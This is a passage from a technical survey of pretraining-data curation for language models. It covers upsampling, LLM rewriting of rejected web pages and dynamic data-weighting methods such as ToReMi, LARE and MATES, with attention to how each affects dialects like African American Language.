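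They compared the two approaches by selecting 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. The cutoff took the top quarter once. Repeating the top 5% and filling the rest of the budget with single copies of other documents gave better results. For example, using the top 5% three times supplies 150 billion tokens, and the next 10% of the pool supplies the other 100 billion. That selection contains only 150 billion distinct tokens, compared with 250 billion for the cutoff. So at a fixed budget, grading can exclude more documents than a cutoff. It brings back lower-scoring text only when the budget is large compared with the pool.

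Olmo 3's developers ranked quality within each of their 24 topics, so a page about food is compared only with other pages about food. The classifier's bias toward certain subjects then can't change how much text each topic gets.

The developers set the topic shares separately. They trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mix, and used it to search for the best mix. This mix had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved prediction of the correct answers on most of the 54 tasks and slightly worsened it on 13. A developer with different tests would get a different mix, but the choice is explicit.

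Ranking within topics doesn't protect a dialect. If the classifier scores AAL low, a food blog written in AAL will rank low among food blogs, and the upsampling curve may leave it out. The report on Olmo 3 doesn't measure how upsampling affects any social group's share of the data.

### Repairing pages before filtering

Small repairs can sometimes save a page from deletion. Vinagre and colleagues removed lines with fewer than 10 letters and repeated lines within each document before applying the cleaning rules. In a test on one collection, this raised the number of documents that passed by 19%, from 9.19 million to 10.94 million.

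Repairs can also damage a page. This repair would delete the lines for cumin, water and the number of servings from the soup recipe in the section on cleaning rules. Only four of the seven remaining lines would be short, so the recipe would now pass FineWeb's short-line rule, but its remaining 46 words would fall below the 50-word minimum for English.

### Rewriting rejected pages with a language model

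A language model can also rewrite whole pages. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with web text that had passed the RefinedWeb rules and deduplication. They had Llama 3.3 70B identify the purpose of each page and then write an improved version. They used a classifier to pick the best tenth of the rewritten pages and mixed these with the best tenth of the originals. The table shows average scores on the same 22 tasks and scale as the DCLM-Baseline tests.

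| Model size | Best original pages | With rewritten pages added | Best originals from a pool twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding rewritten pages helped more than doubling the supply of web text did. About 82% of the rewritten pages came from originals that the quality classifier would have rejected. The 3-billion-parameter result depended on using 60% original and 40% rewritten text, and an even mix scored only 36.4. Training on rewritten pages alone gave worse results than training on the best originals.

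Some of the gain may come from information the 70-billion-parameter rewriting model learned in its own training. Nguyen and colleagues found that it tended to add material when the original was short or disjointed. The MMLU score of the largest model they trained rose from 32.6% to 44.7% with rewritten pages, but only to 35.6% with twice as much web text. Added material can be false, but in the team's tests, models trained with the rewritten pages gave more truthful answers than those trained without them.

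The method takes a lot of computation. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. For the largest test, just processing the 345 billion tokens of original text would take about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly eight times as many as training the 7-billion-parameter model. Generating the new versions would add to that. A developer can spread the computation over several models by training them all on the result.

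In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite text. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. Rewrites earned higher rewards if they improved quality, kept a similar meaning and the same layout, and were no more than 1.25 times as long as the original. The method was up to 87 times faster than Nguyen and colleagues' and gave better results on the same 22 tasks.

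| Text added to the best original pages | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Pages with small edits only (ProX) | 19.6 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' rewritten pages | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Yu and Xiong's rewritten pages | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |

A model this small has little knowledge of its own to add, so the result suggests that rewriting itself helps. Staying close to the original also seems to help. Yu and Xiong's rewritten pages kept 95% of the originals' key points. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter rewriter without the rewards for meaning, layout and length, the score of the 400-million-parameter model fell from 21.7 to 19.5.

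Rewritten text isn't always better for training than natural text. The developers of Olmo 3 tested five kinds of text that Su and colleagues had generated from web pages for Nemotron-CC. Only the question-and-answer pairs were worth using. The other four kinds, including rewritten pages, did worse than natural text.

### What rewriting does to style and dialect

Rewriting makes text more uniform. Nguyen and colleagues found fewer distinct two-word sequences in rewritten pages than in the same amount of original text. Yu and Xiong found that imitating Wikipedia lowered the scores of the two larger models in their tests, which they think is partly due to a loss of variety. Selecting rewritten pages with a classifier could make the text even more uniform, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that a Wikipedia-like style alone can raise a page's educational score.

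Dialect is at particular risk because a rewriter may treat it as bad grammar. Paraphrasing, which Yu and Xiong describe as fixing grammatical errors and improving fluency, was the most common change their model made. In AAL, "She been told him", with stress on "been", means she told him long ago. A rewriter might change this to "She has told him", which loses the dialect and part of the meaning. None of the rewards specifically protects dialect, so a version in mainstream English could still score well. Yu and Xiong acknowledge that rewritten text may carry the rewriting model's biases.

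Neither team's main experiments measure the effect of rewriting on a dialect or social group. Both teams mix in original pages, but a quality classifier already favoured those pages, so they may contain little dialect to make up for what rewriting removes. Counting retained pages wouldn't reveal this loss, because a rewritten page still covers the same subject and names the same people, so it would count as retained.

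ProX should preserve more of an author's wording than the other methods in the table because it makes only small edits, mainly deleting or tidying pieces of text. It raised scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 to 2.8 for Yu and Xiong's small rewriter. To test how a rewriter affects dialect, a developer could run it on transcripts of known AAL speakers, count the dialect's grammatical features before and after, and have native speakers check whether the meaning stayed the same.

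## Changing data weights during training

A model that has trained on hundreds of explanations of photosynthesis gains little from another one. A page of advanced mathematics may be useless to a model early in training and valuable later. The weights in the previous section can't reflect such changes, because developers set them before training begins. Dynamic weighting recalculates weights during training, using measurements of the model.

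*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* argues that filtering or resampling text before training often sacrifices diversity, and that adjusting data weights during training generalises better. If so, this approach might reduce the waste and bias of static filters.

### What to weight, and by which signal

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides reweighting methods into those that weight individual examples and those that weight whole sources, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. Weighting by topic falls in between.

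Most methods rely on one of these signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's prediction error on a text | Almost nothing, since training computes it anyway |
| Gradient | The size and direction of the parameter change that would reduce that error fastest | Moderate |
| Estimated influence | How much training on a text would reduce the error on other text that the developer cares about | Usually the highest |

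Pre-training usually uses each document only once, so there is no record of how the model did on it before. A method for changing data weights during training must therefore average over a source or topic, use the loss when the document comes up, or train a second model to predict which documents will help.

Drawing a text a tenth as often takes less computation than drawing it at the usual rate and scaling its loss to a tenth, because training has to process the whole text each time it is drawn, whatever weight its loss gets.

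### ToReMi's two stages

Zhu and colleagues designed ToReMi to weight text by topic and to treat high loss differently as training goes on. Early in training, high loss suggests that the model hasn't learned a topic yet. If the loss is still high later, the method treats the text as probable noise.

Every 100 steps, ToReMi compares a topic's average loss with the overall average. If the topic's loss is higher, its weight w rises in stage one, which lasts until step 4,000:

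w ← min{5.0, w + α(L_topic − L_average)}

In stage two, the weight falls by the same rule:

w ← max{0.1, w − α(L_topic − L_average)}

The scaling factor α is 1.0. Suppose a topic has a loss of 3.6 and the overall average is 3.2. The difference is 0.4, so the topic's weight goes from 1 to 1.4 at the first update. If the difference stayed at 0.4, the weight would change as follows:

| Updates | Weight |
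|---|---|
| Stage one, after 1 | 1.4 |
| Stage one, after 10 | 5.0 (the upper limit) |
| Stage two, after 1 | 4.6 |
| Stage two, after 12 | 0.2 |
| Stage two, after 13 | 0.1 (the lower limit) |

Within 1,300 steps of the switch, the topic would go from counting five times as much as normal to counting a tenth as much. The difference would often shrink as the model learned the topic, but it might persist for poetry, whose wording is hard to predict however well a model has learned it. (The formula printed for stage two also lowers the weight of topics with below-average loss. This is probably a sign error, because it would push almost every topic toward the minimum.)

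The test was very small, with a 124-million-parameter model and 2.6 billion tokens. On ordinary data, every version of ToReMi had a lower average than standard training on a set of language-understanding tests, although the paper's abstract describes consistently superior performance. The full method averaged 62.47, against 62.99 for standard training. It scored 72.80 against 74.64 on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, and 55.23 against 59.20 on RTE, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE difference could be chance, since it amounts to 11 of the 277 validation questions.

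ToReMi's gain of 1.9 points came from a test in which Zhu and colleagues added noise to the training data and raised the upper limit to 10. The method may therefore help with a dirty corpus, but there is no good evidence that it improves training on a normal one. Large models also tolerate noisy text better than small ones, so the case for using stage two on them is weaker.

An earlier method, PRESENCE, has the same two stages but uses gradients. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, score each small group of examples by the squared length of its gradient. After standardising the scores within a batch, they give group i the weight

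w_i = e^(τ·s_i) / Σ_j e^(τ·s_j)

Here s_i is the group's score, and τ is 1 for the first 100,000 steps and −1 for the remaining 900,000. In the first stage, a group with a score of 1 therefore has e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a group with a score of −1. In the second stage, the ratio is reversed.

PRESENCE raised the scores of the smaller of two multilingual models by 0.1 to 3.9 points on every test. The larger model gained up to 20 points, but its baseline looks faulty because, with ordinary training, it scored 64.2 on one question-answering test while the smaller model scored 72.9. Training took 30% longer with PRESENCE.

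### Weighting sources

Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, treat the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. The payoff from a source is the model's current loss on it, so the method favours sources that the model predicts poorly. With K sources, it draws source i with probability

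(1 − K·ε) · e^(ε′·R_i) / Σ_j e^(ε′·R_j) + ε

R_i is a moving average of the source's rewards, adjusted for how often the method draws it. The exploration rate ε shrinks over time, and ε′ is its value at the previous step. The final term keeps every source's probability above zero. With 22 sources and 100,000 steps, each still has at least a 0.12% chance of being drawn at the end.

Albalak and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens from the 22 sources in the Pile. Online mixing reached the final perplexity of the best fixed mix in 19% fewer steps, with negligible extra time. It had the best perplexity of the four methods on nine sources and the worst on four, including both collections of general web text.

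The mix had mostly settled after 40,000 of the 100,000 steps. A fixed mix with those proportions might therefore have done nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The method does seem to beat an untuned mix. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it again on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with up to 30 billion tokens. The method improved perplexity and MMLU scores over the corpus's default proportions, but so did DoReMi, which uses small trial models to choose a fixed mix.

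Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, report larger gains from doing roughly the opposite. Their method, LARE, leaves the mix of text unchanged and makes high-loss sources count less. A source's weight is proportional to

1 / √loss

and the method rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the training tokens. Suppose general knowledge makes up seven eighths of the tokens and has a loss of 2.4, while mathematics makes up the rest and has a loss of 0.6. Mathematics then gets twice the weight of general knowledge, 1.78 against 0.89.

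The argument for this rule is that high-loss text tends to produce noisier gradients, which a lower weight offsets. Li, Zhang and colleagues derive the square root from a simple statistical model and present the derivation as motivation for the rule, not as a law of language models. They also prove, for another simple model, that changing the mix can't always achieve what changing the weights can. Adding mathematical text to the mix gives the model more examples, while raising the text's weight makes each example change the parameters more.

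They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code:

| Test | Equal weights | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 29.7 | 46.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 15.8 | 24.8 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 17.7 | 24.4 |
| MBPP, short programs | 9.8 | 15.4 |

Most of that gain may come from better weights rather than from changing them during training. In a smaller test with 30 billion tokens, the GSM8K score was 27.7 with equal weights, 38.6 with a fixed double weight for mathematics, and 39.8 with LARE. The fixed weight also matched LARE on MMLU, and LARE's weights hardly changed after the warm-up period. LARE's practical advantage is that a developer doesn't need several training runs to find a good fixed weight.

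### Weighting single examples by loss

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, weight each example by comparing its loss with others in the same batch. They first put the losses on a scale from −1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If h is an example's position on that scale, their main rule, LinUpper, gives it the score

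s = min(h + 1, 1)

An alternative, Quadratic, favours examples in the middle:

s = 1 − h²

Under either rule, the final weight is proportional to e^(s/r). The setting r starts high, which keeps the weights nearly equal, and falls during training. Here are the weights for an invented batch of four examples when r is 1:

| Loss | Equal weights | LinUpper | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25% | 12% | 15% |
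| 2.5 | 25% | 20% | 31% |
| 3.0 | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| 4.0 | 25% | 34% | 15% |

LinUpper reduces the weight of easy text, such as boilerplate that the model already predicts well, and keeps a single very hard example from dominating. Quadratic also reduces the weight of the hardest text, on the theory that it may be noise.

In tests on models with about 300 million parameters, LinUpper lowered perplexity on Common Crawl text by about 7% compared with equal weights. Quadratic raised it by about 15%, apparently because reducing the weight of hard examples removed a lot that was worth learning from ordinary web text. Both rules made the model slightly worse at predicting code.

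The largest test trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 175 billion tokens from FineWeb. LinUpper raised the average score on 19 tasks from 49.8 to 51.1, with almost no extra computation. Sow and colleagues note that the most extreme version of their rule performs poorly. It puts all the weight on the harder half of the data, which makes it a filter reapplied at every step.

### Estimating which text will help

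Loss shows how badly a model predicts a text, but not whether training on it would improve anything else. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, estimate this directly:

1. Train the current model for one step on a sample text, and measure how much its error falls on a reference task. Undo the step and repeat with other texts.
2. Train a small language model to predict these results from the text alone.
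3. Score the whole corpus with the small model, and draw a fifth of it at random, favouring high scores.
4. Train on that selection for 10,000 steps, then start again.

In the MATES experiments, models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters were trained on 25 billion tokens from C4. Compared with random selection, MATES raised the average score on nine tests from 44.5 to 45.8 for the smaller model and from 46.4 to 47.5 for the larger one. It increased total computation by 28% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

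Scoring texts one at a time overlooks repetition, because two near-copies can both score highly even though the second adds little. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) extends MATES to estimate the combined effect of texts. It reports relative gains over random selection of 10.1% and 4.2% in two settings, where selection took 12.2% and 6.7% of the total computation.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, choose text at every training step. For each candidate, they estimate the parameter change u that it would cause and calculate

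score = η·(u · g) − η²·(u · G)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the direction that would reduce the error on a target set, and G is the sum of the changes from texts already chosen for that step. The first term raises the score of text that moves the model toward the target, and the second lowers the score of text that repeats what the chosen texts already contribute. OPUS then draws from the candidates at random, favouring high scores. To save computation, it scores only 512 tokens of each candidate, and the whole process adds 4.7% to the computation needed for training.

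### Comparisons with static filters

| Method | Largest test described here | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online data mixing | 1 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | Best of three fixed mixes | 19% fewer steps |
| MATES | 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | Random selection | +1.1 points |
| LinUpper | 7 billion parameters, 175 billion tokens | Equal weights | +1.35 points |
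| LARE | 1.5 billion parameters, 240 billion tokens | Equal weights | +7.8 points |
| OPUS | 1.5 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | Random selection | +2.2 points |

Most of these results don't show whether a dynamic method beats a good static filter. Sow and colleagues, for example, compared LinUpper to equal weighting on FineWeb, but not to ordinary training on FineWeb-Edu.

Yu and colleagues also compared MATES with static methods. For the smaller model, SemDeDup and a quality filter based on a language model's judgements both scored 45.2, against 45.8 for MATES. For the larger model, SemDeDup scored 47.1 and MATES 47.5. If the nine tests are independent, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about 0.6 points. MATES's lead over random selection is about twice that, but its lead over the best static method could easily be due to chance. SemDeDup also took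 slightly less computation than MATES.

The most relevant comparison is from Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, who tested OPUS against established static filters on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. They report that OPUS beat the filters, and that combining it with static filters improved training further. But OPUS uses a target set made up of the training documents that most resemble the benchmark questions. A classifier like FineWeb-Edu's has no such target, so some of the advantage may come from the target set and not from choosing text during training. A fairer test would give a static filter the same target set.

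The tests are also small by current standards. The longest run used 240 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the filtered English web text prepared for Beam. Researchers at Google, IBM, Apple, ByteDance and Alibaba have worked on dynamic weighting, but none of their papers reports using its method to train a released model. The developers described so far chose their weights in advance. Olmo 3's team tuned its mix with small trial models, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* describes Abdin and colleagues doing much the same.

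### Why high loss is ambiguous

A text's loss has two parts. One is unpredictability that no model could remove, and the other is what this model hasn't learned yet. Only the second is a reason to train on the text, but the training program measures only the total. These figures are invented:

| Text | Unpredictable to any model | Not yet learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
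| Random letters | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Post in a rare dialect | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

A rule based on loss treats the random letters and the dialect post alike. Favouring high loss wastes computation on gibberish, while penalising it reduces the influence of a dialect that the model still needs to learn.

Gradient size has the same problem. Thakkar and colleagues found that their scores were high on average both for text with shuffled words and for normal text from an unfamiliar domain. They also suspect that the scores depend on how much text a language has in the corpus. A method like PRESENCE could therefore treat text in a language with little data as noise and reduce its weight for the last 90% of training.

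The direction of an example's gradient can help identify noise. In *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2026) favour examples whose gradients would move a model's parameters toward those of an existing trained model. They tested this on six image datasets after giving 60% of the images wrong labels. Their method averaged 73.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 47.4% for a method based on gradient size. But a method that imitates an existing model may also copy its weaknesses, for example by mistaking text for noise if it is in a dialect that model never learned.

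### What the rules could do to a dialect

Penedo and colleagues' perplexity figures for their FineWeb model give a rough idea of the possible effect on African American Language (AAL). Taking the logarithm of perplexity gives a loss of about 5.5 on African American tweets and 4.6 on white-aligned ones.

Suppose a developer treated each kind of tweet as a separate category, the overall average loss were 4.6, and the losses didn't change. ToReMi would raise the weight of the African American tweets to 5.0 in stage one, then cut it to 0.1 within six updates in stage two. LARE would give them about 9% less weight than the white-aligned tweets. Online mixing would favour them throughout. The effect on a dialect thus depends heavily on the rule, so "dynamic" methods can't be called fair or unfair as a class.

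Developers rarely treat a dialect as its own category. A method that weights sources or topics gives a post in AAL the same weight as everything else in its category, so it can't correct an imbalance within that category.

Methods based on influence can also exclude people through their choice of target. OPUS favours text that helps with documents resembling benchmark questions, and most benchmarks use standard written English. A quality classifier's reference set creates a similar bias. Drawing text at random softens the effect, but a group with consistently low scores still has more of its text left out. If a method like MATES selected 20% of ordinary documents in each of five independent rounds, but only 5% of those in a dialect, it would never use 33% of the ordinary documents and 77% of the dialect documents.

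Like fixed weights, dynamic weights can't restore deleted text, and nearly all of these experiments started from filtered corpora. Yu and colleagues used C4, whose blocklist had already removed many of the pages labelled as AAL. Sow and colleagues used FineWeb, and the OPUS tests used FineWeb and its educational subset. To avoid the exclusions described earlier, a developer would have to loosen the filters first, then rely on the weights to limit the influence of the extra low-quality text. None of these experiments tests this approach on the raw crawl.

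None of the studies measures how dynamic weighting affects a dialect or social group. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the weights may alter the influence of biases in the data and that they didn't evaluate this. Measuring the effect would take fairly little extra work for a developer with reliable group labels, because training already calculates the weights. The developer could record the average weight of each group's text, multiply it by how often training draws that text, and compare the result with the figure for all other text. Recording the weights throughout training would matter, since a method like ToReMi can give a group's text extra weight in the first stage and almost none in the second.
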